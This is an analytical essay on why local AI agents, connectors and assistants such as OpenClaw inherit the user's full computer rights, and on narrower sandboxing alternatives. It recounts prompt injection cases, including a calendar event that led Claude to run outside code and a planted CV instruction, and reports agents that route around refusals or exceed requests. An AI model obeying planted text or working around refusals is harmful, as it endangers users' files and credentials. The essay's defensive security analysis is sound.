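# Local AI agents installed with the user's full rights: causes, risks and narrower alternatives

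## How a program on a desktop computer gets its rights

A local agent is software on a person's own computer that uses a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to choose actions and carry them out through tools. It can search files, run commands, edit documents or operate a browser. Installing one often adds a command-line program, connectors to other services, a browser helper and sometimes a background service, which the operating system starts automatically and keeps running. Many of these components permanently hold all the rights of the person who installed them. One explanation is that developers have no standard way to request a single narrow right from the operating system or another program, so they request full rights. Testing that explanation requires knowing what desktop systems already offered before agents arrived.

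### The agent loop

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that act for a person by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In one of its examples, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarize what happened and save the summary to a text file. The program around the model sends it this request and a list of the available tools. The model produces text that names a tool and its inputs, such as an email search with a search term. The program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces the next call, and the loop continues until the file exists and the agent reports back. Because the model only produces text, ordinary programs do everything that touches the disk or the network, and the operating system applies its usual rules to them.

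Tools come from many developers, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives them a common format. An MCP server is a connector that sends the agent a description of each tool it offers, receives the agent's calls and returns the results. It can run on a remote machine or as a process on the user's computer. The descriptions go into the model's input because the model needs them to use the tools. Skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and often code, reach the model in much the same way.

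### Inheritance

When a user logs on, Windows checks the password and creates an access token, an object that records the user's identity, groups and privileges. According to Microsoft's *Access tokens*, every process (a running program) that executes on the user's behalf has a copy of that token. When the process tries to open a file or another protected object, Windows checks the token to decide whether to allow it. By default, access depends on who the user is and hardly at all on which program requests it.

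A new process automatically inherits a copy of its parent's token, according to O'Reilly's *What Is a Token?*, a chapter from a Windows programming guide. Microsoft's *How User Account Control works* explains that the program that displays the desktop is the parent from which all other processes the user starts inherit their token. So an agent that someone opens from a desktop icon has the user's token, as do the command shell that the agent opens and any script that the shell runs.

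Linux and macOS attach a user ID to each process. *Chrome Android Sandbox Design*, a document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, says that all applications on desktop systems typically run under one user ID and often have equal access to files. O'Reilly's *Application Permissions*, a chapter on Android security, says the fundamental assumption of the traditional model is that every app that runs for a user gets the same privileges.

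A parent process can start a child process with fewer rights than its own. Windows includes a function that makes a restricted copy of a token, with some privileges deleted and some group memberships disabled. Linux lets a process accept a filter that limits its requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and further filters can only tighten those limits. Chrome uses such filters to confine the helper processes that handle web pages. Developers therefore had ways to run a component with fewer rights long before anyone shipped a language-model agent. But the developer has to decide in advance what the component will never need, and these mechanisms provide no way for the component to request access to another folder if it later needs one.

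### User, administrator and service rights

Windows gives an administrator two tokens at logon: a standard user token, with the administrative privileges removed, and a token with full administrator rights. Windows uses the standard token for the desktop and everything started from it. When a program needs the full token, Windows shows an elevation prompt, in which the user must consent or enter a password. A program needs administrator rights to install software into system folders or change the system clock, but it can read the user's own email without them.

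A background service can run under the user's account or a system account, and the most powerful system accounts can do more than the user can. Microsoft's *LocalSystem Account* describes a built-in Windows account that has access to most objects on the system and is not tied to whoever is logged on. The account's privileges include debugging other processes and impersonating other users. Microsoft says most services do not need this level of privilege and recommends two more limited accounts, LocalService and NetworkService.

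The boundary between user and administrator protects the operating system and the other accounts on the machine, but it does little to protect a user's files from the user's own programs. On a personal computer, those files are mostly what an attacker would want. The home folder usually holds the user's documents, the private keys a developer uses to log in to servers, and the browser's profile, including its history and the cookies that keep the user signed in to websites. A program with plain user rights can generally open all of these without an elevation prompt, although a browser may encrypt some of its data and a key may have a passphrase. macOS also requires consent for access to some categories of data, which Apple says include contacts, calendars and photos. Even so, a program can do most of the damage that matters to an individual without ever asking for administrator rights.

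### How phones differ

Android uses the same mechanism but gives each app its own user ID, so the kernel keeps apps apart as it would keep apart two people sharing a computer. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox*, an app that tries to read another app's data fails because it lacks the privileges. iPhones also keep apps apart but use a different method. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, every third-party app has its own home directory and can reach other information only through services that the system explicitly provides. Signed entitlements, which are declarations that no one can alter after signing, control which features and user data an app can reach.

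An Android app must name each extra permission it needs. According to Android Developers' *Permissions on Android*, the system grants low-risk permissions at installation, but an app must request riskier ones, such as access to the microphone, while it is running. Google advises developers to wait until the user presses the button for a feature that needs the permission. Android Developers' *Request runtime permissions* explains that Android draws the dialog itself and the app cannot customize it. The app must also check that it still has the permission each time it performs the operation. Since Android 11, the dialog for location, microphone and camera has offered an "Only this time" option, and the system resets the sensitive permissions of apps that the user has not used for a few months, according to Android Developers.

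Phones did not always work this way. Android 5.1 and earlier granted an app's declared permissions automatically, so the user had no separate chance to refuse one of them. Defining narrow permissions did not by itself ensure that apps received only narrow rights.

### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The phone design follows an older principle called least privilege. In 1975 the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder included it among eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of programs to examine when a privilege has been misused.

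"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" (1975) mainly concerns computers that several people share, and its examples are about people. An airline reservation agent, for instance, should be able to book seats without being able to print the passenger list. Desktop systems adopted this focus on users. They separate one user from another reasonably well but apply the principle of least privilege far less to the programs of a single user, although the paper's wording covers both users and programs.

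Those programs have what is usually called ambient authority, meaning that they get their rights merely from the account they run under, without asking for them. The alternative is to give a program specific rights one at a time. *The Confused Deputy*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a Unix example in which a launcher opens a single file and passes the open handle to a compiler (a program that translates source code into something a machine can run). The compiler can write to that file but cannot get a handle to another by guessing. This doesn't help if the compiler also runs with the user's full rights, because it could then open the other file by name.

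Ambient authority causes the kind of failure that *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) illustrates with a story from a company that sold time on shared computers. The company kept its compiler in a system directory and gave it a licence to write files there so that it could store usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had the licence, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

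In Hardy's account, the code that wrote the output was correct until the company added the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and no way to keep them apart. A confused deputy in this sense is a program tricked into using its own rights on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy found the obvious repairs inadequate. Checking for the billing file's name would miss the other sensitive files in the directory, and banning writes to the whole directory would block people who had a legitimate reason to write there. The company added a system call that let the compiler specify which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

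His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies an object and authorizes its use. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it.

### Text that becomes an instruction

Programmers decide what a compiler will do before anyone runs it, whereas an agent's next action may come from text it has just read. In prompt injection, someone plants text in content that an agent reads, and the agent follows it as an instruction. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the system to approve the candidate for interview. The system acts on the line instead of treating it as part of the document.

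The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which input to a website runs as a database command. Developers can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data in separate channels, but language models have no such separation. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025) that filters, training and markers around untrusted text are all attempts to impose this distinction on a technology that lacks it. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the explanation that inside the model "there is only ever 'next token'", the next fragment of text to predict. The NCSC therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy".

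The comparison with Hardy's compiler is useful partly because it shows how an agent differs. His compiler had one piece of code for statistics and another for debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. An agent's model receives the user's request, a stranger's email and a tool description in one stream of text, and it has no separate place to attach authority to each. The Record reports the NCSC's view that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. That seems right about the model itself but less clearly right about the software around it, because even a badly confused deputy can do little harm if it holds few rights.

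Agents also need to act on some of what they read. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that has to summarize an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. It discovers that the issue depends on a second one and summarizes both, as the user would have wanted. In an attack, too, text that the agent reads changes what it does. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish the two cases by where the new instruction came from and how far it changed the task, but current agents have no reliable way to establish where an instruction came from.

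Agents also don't fit the phone model, in which a developer builds an app for a fixed set of purposes and picks permissions to match, because nobody knows an agent's task until the user types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done. The least privilege for that task is permission to open the issue and write in its comment box, with no access to the rest of GitLab or the browser session. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right set of permissions changes. The agent could clear its memory and start again with a new set, which is safe but discards useful context. If it keeps the context, whatever component chooses the new permissions may be relying on text that a stranger wrote.

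### What a permission bridge would have to do

A permission bridge is a shared interface that an agent uses to request one specific right. The bridge grants that right for a limited time and enforces it from outside the agent.

To grant a right such as commenting on issue 745 in GitLab, an operating system would need a way to identify that action, but it deals with files, processes and network connections. Rules about clicks and keystrokes do not help much, since the same click can post a comment or delete a project. Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, a research system that applies its rules to the messages a browser sends to a website. Posting a comment is recognizable in those messages, but ceLLMate relies on the website's developers for information about them. An operating system would therefore need applications to help it grant rights of this kind.

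Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, and they noted that this implies a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request. On a desktop computer, a program inherits the user's identity from the program that starts it, which makes the source harder to identify. The file system may be unable to distinguish a script started by an agent from the user's own text editor.

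The user has to grant rights through a prompt that the agent cannot answer for itself. Android's permission dialog meets this condition, as does the Windows elevation prompt in its default setting, where it appears on a separate screen that only Windows processes can access. Microsoft acknowledges that malware can display an imitation of that screen. An imitation that asks for a password may capture it, but the user's answer does not give the malware administrator rights. An approval prompt, which an agent's own software shows the user before an action, lacks this protection because the same software displays the question and acts on the answer.

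Enforcement has to happen outside the agent because a model trained to stay within its permissions is a probabilistic checker. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that if such a checker correctly refuses unauthorized access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the remaining 1%. The kernel, or the application that owns the data, has to enforce permissions, and it should refuse any access that has not been granted.

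Grants also have to expire, which is difficult when the access is in use. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that if an owner revokes access while a program is using a file, letting the program finish may expose more data, but stopping it may ruin the work. Revoking an agent's access halfway through a long task poses the same choice. Finally, the bridge has to record what it granted and to whom. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that records could replace prevention, since a clever attacker can undo them, so the record would have to be kept where the agent can't change it.

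Microsoft's *Administrator protection* describes a Windows feature that is a partial precedent for making rights expire and recording when they are granted, although as of April 2026 Microsoft had pulled it from an earlier update and not yet released it again. When a user approves an administrative task, Windows creates an administrator token under a hidden account, issues it only to the process that requested it and destroys it when that process ends. Windows can also log each approval or refusal, with the name of the application. But the token carries full administrator rights, so a program that needs to change one setting gets far more access than that for as long as it runs. The feature also doesn't change ordinary user rights, so an agent that never requests elevation can still read the user's files without triggering a prompt or an entry in that log.

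## 2024 to 2025: connectors and coding agents that run as the user

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024. By July 2025, researchers could download the source code of 2,562 MCP servers listed in a single online directory. On a user's computer, each server was an ordinary program with the rights of the person who started it. Browser helpers and coding agents worked the same way.

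### How a local MCP server starts

To add a local MCP server, the user or an installer puts an entry in the configuration file of the agent's app. The entry names a command and its arguments, and may set environment variables, which are named values that a program receives when it starts. These often include an access key for a web service. The app runs the command, and the new process sends back a list of its tools. The two then exchange messages over standard input and output, the text channels that command-line programs use. Anthropic's *Desktop changelog* (2026) describes a panel that shows the command and arguments of a local server that an administrator has set up but hides the values of its environment variables.

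The command specifies which program runs but doesn't limit which files that program can open. The server inherits the user's rights from the app, so a server that reports the weather can also read the user's documents and private login keys.

Environment variables pass from parent to child in the same way. *Your coding agent has your keys*, a post on a personal blog, gives the example of a developer who sets a GitHub access token in a terminal and then starts an agent there. The agent and every program it starts receive the token unless someone deliberately removes it.

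The agent's app could have started each server with fewer rights, since Windows can restrict a token and macOS and Linux can sandbox a process. But the app's maker does not know which files and websites someone else's server needs, so it would have to rely on the server's developer to declare them, as Android developers do with app permissions. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) found no built-in mechanism in MCP's architecture for limiting what a server can access. It treats designing one as an open problem, partly because MCP servers, unlike phone apps, have no well-defined set of uses. That reason is convincing for a server that runs any command it receives, but less so for the weather server, whose developer knows exactly which website it contacts. The missing-standard explanation therefore fits local MCP servers fairly well, because operating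 systems could enforce limits but developers had no shared way to state them.

### What MCP servers can do

Li and colleagues collected their 2,562 servers from MCP Market, a directory, and analysed the source code without running it. They looked for calls to functions that open files, use the network, manage memory or control the system, for example by starting another program. They found network calls in 1,438 servers (56%), system calls in 1,237 (48%), file calls in 613 (24%) and memory calls in 25 (1%).

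Many servers appear to hold file access that they have no use for. The scan found no file calls in 1,949 servers, about three quarters of the sample, yet any of these that ran on a user's computer could read every file that the user could. The number of servers that never touch the user's files is probably lower, because the scan skipped third-party libraries and a server can also reach files through another program that it starts. The counts do not show that any server misuses its rights, since a server that connects an agent to a web service, for example, has to use the network.

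Li and colleagues also compared servers by popularity, measured by the stars that users give a project on GitHub. They concluded that less popular servers make more aggressive use of dangerous functions, and they describe their figures as counts of function calls. But the totals add up to exactly 2,562, the number of servers, so the figures must count servers. Read that way, they point in the opposite direction:

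| GitHub stars | Servers | With file calls | With system calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 1,837 | 367 (20%) | 834 (45%) |
| 11–100 | 504 | 122 (24%) | 238 (47%) |
| 101–1,000 | 164 | 86 (52%) | 112 (68%) |
| 1,001–10,000 | 47 | 29 (62%) | 43 (91%) |
| Over 10,000 | 10 | 9 (90%) | 10 (100%) |

Popular projects probably have more code and so are more likely to contain at least one such call. A user therefore cannot avoid servers with broad abilities by choosing well-known ones, though this greater likelihood does not make popular servers more dangerous.

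Two of the servers that Li and colleagues examined closely show where narrower rights would help. One, blog-publisher, manages blog posts by running Git, a version-tracking program, and by copying files without restriction. It did not check its inputs properly, so an attacker could make it run other commands and reach entire code repositories, including any credentials in them. If it could have opened only the blog's folder, an attacker would have gained little beyond the blog. The other, twitter-mcp, posts to X, and a malicious operator could change a post before publishing it. Limiting file access would not prevent that, because the server's job is to publish posts.

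A search for function calls cannot establish which rights a server needs. The toolkit in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) follows that search by running the server in an isolated container, feeding it test inputs and monitoring what it does. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) goes further for file access. Its scanner infers a least-privilege boundary for each tool, runs the server and checks whether the tool will return the contents of a planted file outside that boundary. A tool that reports only the number of lines in the file is not flagged. The check is in effect a test for confused deputies. The scanner has to infer the boundary, which suggests how little a server's developer has to specify.

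### Desktop extensions

Anthropic also distributes MCP servers as Claude Desktop Extensions, which users can install with one click. Each extension is an archive containing the server's code and a manifest file that lists the server's functions. In February 2026 the browser-security company LayerX published *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*. It compares these extensions with Chrome's, which are as easy to install but run inside the browser's sandbox. Claude's extensions run without a sandbox and can read files, execute commands, use stored credentials and change system settings.

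LayerX demonstrated an attack that works when a user has both a calendar connector and an extension that runs commands. The researchers asked Claude to check the latest calendar events and take care of them. One event contained instructions, and Claude followed them, running an outsider's code on the computer without asking for confirmation. LayerX says the flaw affects 50 extensions and more than 10,000 active users, and gave it the maximum severity score of 10.

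Anthropic declined to fix the flaw. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix*, the company told LayerX that the flaw was outside its threat model, the set of attacks it designs against. It described local MCP servers as development tools that users choose to run, with access based on the user's permissions. A spokesperson added that the attack works only if the user has installed these tools and allowed them to run without prompts, and advised the same caution as with any third-party software.

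Anthropic is right on two details. LayerX says the extensions have "full system privileges", but they have only the user's rights, not an administrator's. The figure of 10,000 users also overstates the reach of the demonstrated attack, which requires a particular combination of connectors and settings. Neither detail makes much difference to someone who has that combination, because their own account can access their documents and credentials. The comparison with third-party software is weaker, because a user who installs a text editor does not expect it to follow instructions in a calendar invitation.

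Anthropic could have limited extensions in two ways, neither of which depended on a standard shared with other companies. It could have run them in an operating-system sandbox, so that an extension that only looks up web pages could not read the user's documents. A sandbox would do less to limit an extension whose purpose is to run commands. For those extensions, LayerX proposes that calendar data never reach them unless the user has explicitly consented at least once. Anthropic could have required that consent in its own app, although the rule would have been hard to apply strictly because it is difficult to trace an instruction to its source.

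In a 23 June release, Anthropic (2026) removed the option to install extensions from local files in versions of the app it lists under "3P", whose settings an organization's administrators can manage. The change limits where an extension can come from but does not reduce an extension's rights once it is installed.

### Browser helpers

A browser confines its extensions to a sandbox, so Chrome and other Chromium-based browsers provide native messaging for extensions that need help from a program on the computer. A developer places a manifest in one of the browser's folders that gives the program's location and the IDs of the extensions that may call it. When one of those extensions makes a call, the browser starts the program. It runs outside the sandbox with the user's rights, and the manifest does not limit what it can do.

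In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found such a manifest on his Mac, in the Brave browser's folder. He had installed Claude Desktop but none of Anthropic's browser extensions. His That Privacy Guy blog post, *Anthropic silently installed a spyware bridge on my machine*, reports an audit of a second computer, where Claude Desktop had put identical manifests in the folders of seven browsers, though only Chrome and Brave were installed. The app had created the Chrome manifest in December 2025 and the other six in January 2026, and its logs recorded 31 installations. Hanff concluded that the app rewrites the files every time it starts, so deleting them has no lasting effect. He saw no request for consent and no setting that listed the manifests.

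Hanff acknowledges that the helper does nothing until a matching extension calls it. Once connected, Claude can use the browser much as its owner does. Anthropic's *Use Claude Code with Chrome*, which documents a similar link for the company's coding agent, says that Claude shares the browser's login state. Claude can therefore act on any site where the user is signed in, such as a bank or an employer's internal system.

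Hanff calls the installation spyware. Malwarebytes' *Researcher claims Claude Desktop installs “spyware” on macOS* (2026) disagrees, noting that native messaging is a standard mechanism and that the bridge can't do anything without an extension. Malwarebytes still criticizes Anthropic for installing the bridge silently, and says it gives attackers more to target on every computer that has it. That judgement seems fairer, since no one has shown that the bridge collected any data.

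Some of Hanff's security arguments are also stronger than others. He cites Anthropic's own tests of its browser extension, in which prompt injection succeeded in 23.6% of attempts without defences and 11.2% with them, but he uses the first figure when he says the feature is open to compromise "roughly one time in four". He also argues that an attacker would have to trigger a prompt or gain higher privileges to add the manifest. His own audit suggests that neither is necessary, since Claude Desktop added seven manifests without them, and malware with the user's rights could presumably do the same. The manifest matters more if an attacker compromises one of the approved extensions, because an extension cannot normally start a program outside the sandbox and the manifest gives it one to call.

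Malwarebytes had found no response from Anthropic when it published its article on 22 April. That Privacy Guy's *Media coverage since the initial post* reports that the company still had not responded some days later. Hanff then sent a cease-and-desist letter arguing that EU law requires a company to get a user's informed consent before storing such files on their device.

A missing standard does not explain this case. Hanff lists several alternatives that Anthropic could have built with the existing mechanism, including asking the user when the app first opens, adding the manifest only after the user installs the extension, and adding it only to the browser with the extension. Anthropic later introduced a more limited design. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* describes a browser built into the task-running part of the desktop app, which shares nothing from the user's own browser unless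 the user chooses to. The company still recommends the extension for work on a page that the user already has open.

### Coding agents in the user's shell

A coding agent doesn't need a connector to act on the computer. Programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex run commands in the developer's shell. To fix a failing test, for example, the agent reads the code, edits a file, runs the test and uses the output to choose its next command. The test and any scripts it calls also run with the developer's rights. Running the agent this way is convenient because it can use the tools and logins the developer has already set up.

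It also puts the agent close to valuable secrets. *Your coding agent has your keys* points out that many developers keep access keys in their shell configuration files, and that project folders often contain old passwords, logs and deployment settings. The agent can usually also connect to any address on the internet. Each ability is common, but together they could let an agent that follows planted text read a key and send it to an attacker. In May 2026 Anthropic made the home folder the default starting folder for coding sessions in its desktop app. This default does not change the agent's operating-system rights, but it starts the agent among the user's personal files instead of in a single project.

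An agent that a Windows administrator starts has only the standard token, but it can gain full rights if the administrator approves one consent prompt. Delinea, which sells privilege-management software, warns in its documentation *Securing Local AI Agents* that the user is likely to approve that prompt because they asked the agent to do the work.

Delinea's software can remove an agent's administrator rights, stop it from opening a command shell or grant it elevated rights for a fixed period. The software must first identify the agent, which is difficult when the agent is a script. Windows then lists the running program only as Node.js or Python, which run scripts of all kinds, so an administrator has to write a rule that recognizes the agent's own script. Delinea also acknowledges that its software will not stop an agent that acts within the user's existing permissions. One of its features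 blocks access to chosen files, but it does not work on agents that run on Node.js. Tools like this can therefore protect the system from an agent, but they do much less to protect the user's own files.

Here too, the means to set narrower limits already existed. On macOS, a developer can confine a process with a Seatbelt profile, which specifies the files and network addresses the process may use. With App Sandbox, the version Apple supports for app developers, an app declares the access it needs. On Linux, Landlock lets a process restrict its own access to files without needing administrator rights, and the limits also apply to the programs it starts. *Your coding agent has your keys* notes that someone usually has to put these controls around the agent deliberately. The maker of a coding agent could add them to its own product without a standard or anyone else's cooperation, and several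 makers later did.

A tight sandbox, like any limit set in advance, blocks some legitimate work, such as fetching a package from an unfamiliar server or using a tool outside the project's folder. A strict starting limit would be easier to work with if agents had a standard way to request access to another folder or address during a task. The lack of one may explain why makers hesitated to set strict limits, but they could still have blocked access to login keys by default and let the user add exceptions.

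### Approval prompts in place of permissions

Makers had the agent ask before using its rights instead of limiting them. *Your coding agent has your keys* warns that these approval prompts typically run in the same process that reads web pages and other untrusted text, so hostile text can influence how the agent presents an action. Refusing a request also leaves the agent's rights unchanged, and *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, observes that agents are designed to look for another way after a refusal. Some participants said agents did more than they were asked to do, while staying inside the allowed folder.

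Ordinary software bugs can also disable these checks. In May 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug in its desktop app that stopped administrators' rules for individual MCP tools from working in some types of session. In June it fixed another that had made the app ignore the administrator's default rule for tools not listed by name. A local server that runs with the user's rights would normally carry out a call that the app lets through by mistake.

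Permission prompts work only if the user can judge the action, and many do little to help the user judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares prompt designs. Some products ask for permission without giving any context. Claude Code by default shows the raw command, which a programmer may understand but most other people will not. A short command can mislead even a programmer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a project's setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in the script to run.

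Frequent prompts also wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Users had approved actions automatically in 80 reports, and the prompts were uninformative in 31, with some overlap. The paper explains that users accept the risk of automatic approval to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Since the sample includes only problems, it cannot show how often approval goes wrong in normal use. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped the review under time pressure. That study warns against treating repeated approval as a sign that users trust the agent.

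*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, cites Claude Code usage data showing that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. They may be watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong, which could be a better use of attention than answering every prompt. Watching offers little protection, however, against a command that reads a key and sends it away in a second or two.

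Makers responded to the complaints about prompts by letting users answer fewer of them. Copilot CLI, GitHub's command-line agent, lets a user give one approval for a whole session. Since May 2026, Anthropic's desktop app has kept a user's "Always allow" answer for a tool after a restart, although it now also displays what the answer covers. Other settings, such as Copilot CLI's "YOLO" mode and the full version of Auto-Run in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, remove the prompts altogether. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* calls such modes the least secure of the designs it compares. These settings would be far less dangerous if the agent held few rights. Anthropic reports that Claude Code showed 84% fewer prompts when it automatically approved commands inside a sandbox. Without a sandbox, a user who turns off the prompts removes the only check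 on an agent that can do everything their account can.

Permission prompts also work only when someone is at the computer. Anthropic's desktop app can run tasks on a schedule, and in May 2026 the company fixed a bug that stopped a scheduled task from running while an earlier run was waiting for the user to answer a prompt.

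## Early 2026: assistants installed as permanent background services

A coding agent normally stops when the developer closes the terminal, but a personal assistant is more useful if it keeps running. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, can run all the time on its owner's computer. The owner messages it from a phone, through an app such as Telegram or Slack, and it does the work on the computer, where the owner's files and logins are. It can also start work on a schedule. The project's published documentation and release notes show how much access a new user gave the agent by default at different points in 2026.

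### What the installation adds

OpenClaw is built around the gateway, a process that receives messages, assigns them to sessions and applies the rules on which tools the agent may use. The user can register the gateway as a background service with the standard tools listed in OpenClaw's *Daemon*, which are launchd on macOS, systemd on Linux and schtasks (the scheduled-task command) on Windows. According to a Datawhale course, the service starts when the computer boots and restarts after a crash. It is a LaunchAgent on macOS and a systemd user service on Linux, and both run with the user's rights, not an administrator's.

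Messages reach the gateway through channels, one for each messaging service. By default, the owner has to pair an unknown sender first by approving a code, according to OpenClaw's README. After that, everyone who can message the agent shares its authority over tools, according to OpenClaw's *Security trust model*. A colleague in a group chat who has no account on the computer could ask for a file on it, and the agent could open the file with its owner's rights. This resembles Hardy's confused deputy, although nobody has to trick the agent. The developers consider the arrangement fine for people who already trust each other and advise separate gateways for people who don't.

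The gateway can also run commands on nodes, which are other devices the owner has paired with it. Pairing a device was once enough to make its commands available, but since the end of March 2026 the owner has also had to approve it as a node. In August the developers described an exception that is on by default. The gateway automatically approves a new machine on a private network if it can confirm over SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, that the machine holds the expected key under the owner's account.

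All of this requires stored credentials, such as a key for the language model provider and a token for each messaging account. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* describes a database of authentication tokens in OpenClaw's folder, which is in the user's home folder by default. In release 2026.2.26, OpenClaw (2026) added commands for auditing secrets and managing them externally, so that a login profile can contain a reference to a secret instead of the secret itself. That should leave fewer copies on the disk. But the gateway still has to obtain a secret before using it, so an attacker who controls the gateway can probably use the account it unlocks.

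Skills and plugins add abilities, and the project lists them in its own directory, ClawHub. Scheduled tasks, which OpenClaw calls automations or cron jobs, start the agent without a message from anyone.

### From prompts to no prompts

By January 2026, OpenClaw had settings that gave an agent less than the user's full rights. The 12 January version of OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* (2026), which still uses the name Clawdbot, describes an optional sandbox based on Docker, which runs programs in containers with their own files and network settings. Six days later, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) compared the approval system to a safety interlock. A sandboxed agent could run a command on the real computer only if the policy and a list of allowed commands both allowed it and, if the owner required it, a person approved it. By default, OpenClaw refused a command that needed approval if the app that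 shows the prompt was unavailable.

In early April the developers loosened these rules. From release 2026.4.2, OpenClaw (2026) by default ran commands on the user's computer without asking the user or checking a list of allowed commands, a setting the project calls YOLO mode. The change appears in one line under "Changes" in the release notes. The "Breaking" section, where users would look for anything that needs attention, covers only new locations for the settings of two web plugins. Users who had explicitly chosen stricter rules could keep them, but for anyone who relied on the defaults, updating gave the agent more freedom.

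The same release changed what happens when nobody answers a prompt. In May, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed a fallback that let the command run. By July, the same page listed refusal as the default again, and the owner had to choose the permissive fallback explicitly. The rule applies only when OpenClaw asks for approval, so it had little effect on most users of the new default. It did affect cautious users who had turned prompts on, because for a while their agent could run a command when they weren't there to refuse it.

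Later releases added narrower choices without making them the general default. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* (2026) introduced four levels of access for each session: read-only, guarded, workspace and full. Only administrators can choose full access. Existing sessions with no level set kept their previous permissions. As of November, the default settings still let commands run on the user's computer without prompts, but blocked commands in a sandbox, where they could do less damage, until the owner allowed them.

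Since OpenClaw's *v2026.9.1* (2026), the recommended Quick Start has run the gateway in the current terminal until the user presses Ctrl+C, and installing the background service is a separate, later step. Someone trying OpenClaw no longer has to leave a service behind. The custom and automated setup routes work as before, and Quick Start does not narrow the agent's rights while it runs. Quick Start can also reuse an existing Claude Code or Codex login, which saves the user from creating a new key but lets another program use that account.

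### A second model as reviewer

OpenClaw's spring 2026 post *Safer Than YOLO* proposed a compromise called auto mode. Commands that match an allowlist run immediately. OpenClaw sends any other command to a second language model for review, along with the command's arguments, working folder, environment variable names and an automatic analysis of its structure. The reviewer could originally approve a single low-risk command and had to pass anything uncertain to a person. By November it could also approve medium-risk commands, or refuse a command and tell the agent why.

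The owner can choose a stronger model for the reviewer than for the agent. OpenClaw tells the reviewer to treat everything in the command as untrusted data, and if that data contains instructions for the reviewer, the decision goes to a person. The reviewer should reduce both prompts and careless approvals, but it is another probabilistic checker, with the weakness that Christodorescu and colleagues identified. The developers' list of the information it receives also does not include the contents of scripts, so it is no better placed than a person to judge a command that runs one.

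Auto mode limits which commands run, but not what an approved command can open. The developers acknowledge that an approved command can change files as far as the permissions of the computer or sandbox allow. A command may also change between approval and execution, so OpenClaw ties each approval to the exact arguments and folder, tries to identify the script file involved, and refuses to run the command if that file has changed. This gives a person who approves a script some assurance that the same script will run, but if the script turns out to be harmful, it has all the rights of the account.

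### The optional sandbox

In July, OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* stated that sandboxing was off by default. Once the user turns it on, the agent's tools run in a Docker container with no network access, a read-only system and a separate workspace in place of the user's files. Commands in the container do not inherit the gateway's environment variables or any access keys in them. The user can share folders with the container, but by default OpenClaw blocks sharing of the usual locations of credentials, such as the SSH key folder.

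An assistant that only has to keep someone's notes in order could therefore have run with access to little besides the notes. The user would make the notes folder the agent's workspace and give the sandbox read and write access to it. OpenClaw blocks sharing a second folder from elsewhere on the computer unless the user turns on a setting whose name begins with "dangerously". Without a sandbox, the agent can open that folder and everything else in the user's account, even if the setting is off.

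OpenClaw's sandbox never covers the gateway or the connections to messaging services. Elevated mode also lets chosen commands run outside the sandbox, with the full rights of the account they run under. The developers call the sandbox an imperfect boundary that still "materially limits filesystem and process access", which seems a reasonable description.

The developers had practical reasons to leave the sandbox off by default. Docker is not part of Windows or macOS, and users have to build the container image before the sandbox will work. The standard image does not include Node.js, which some skills need, and skills that download packages fail because the container has no network access. If the sandbox had been on for everyone, many new users would have seen an error message before the agent did anything useful. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, as it stood in April, describes a compromise that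 keeps the owner's main conversation on the computer and puts group chats and other channels in the sandbox. This fits the risk fairly well, since other people write in group chats, but it does not protect against a hostile web page that the agent reads during the owner's conversation.

The lack of a standard partly explains this, as it does for coding agents. To add a folder during a task, the user has to edit the configuration and recreate the container. Switching to elevated mode is quicker, but it gives the agent access to far more than that folder.

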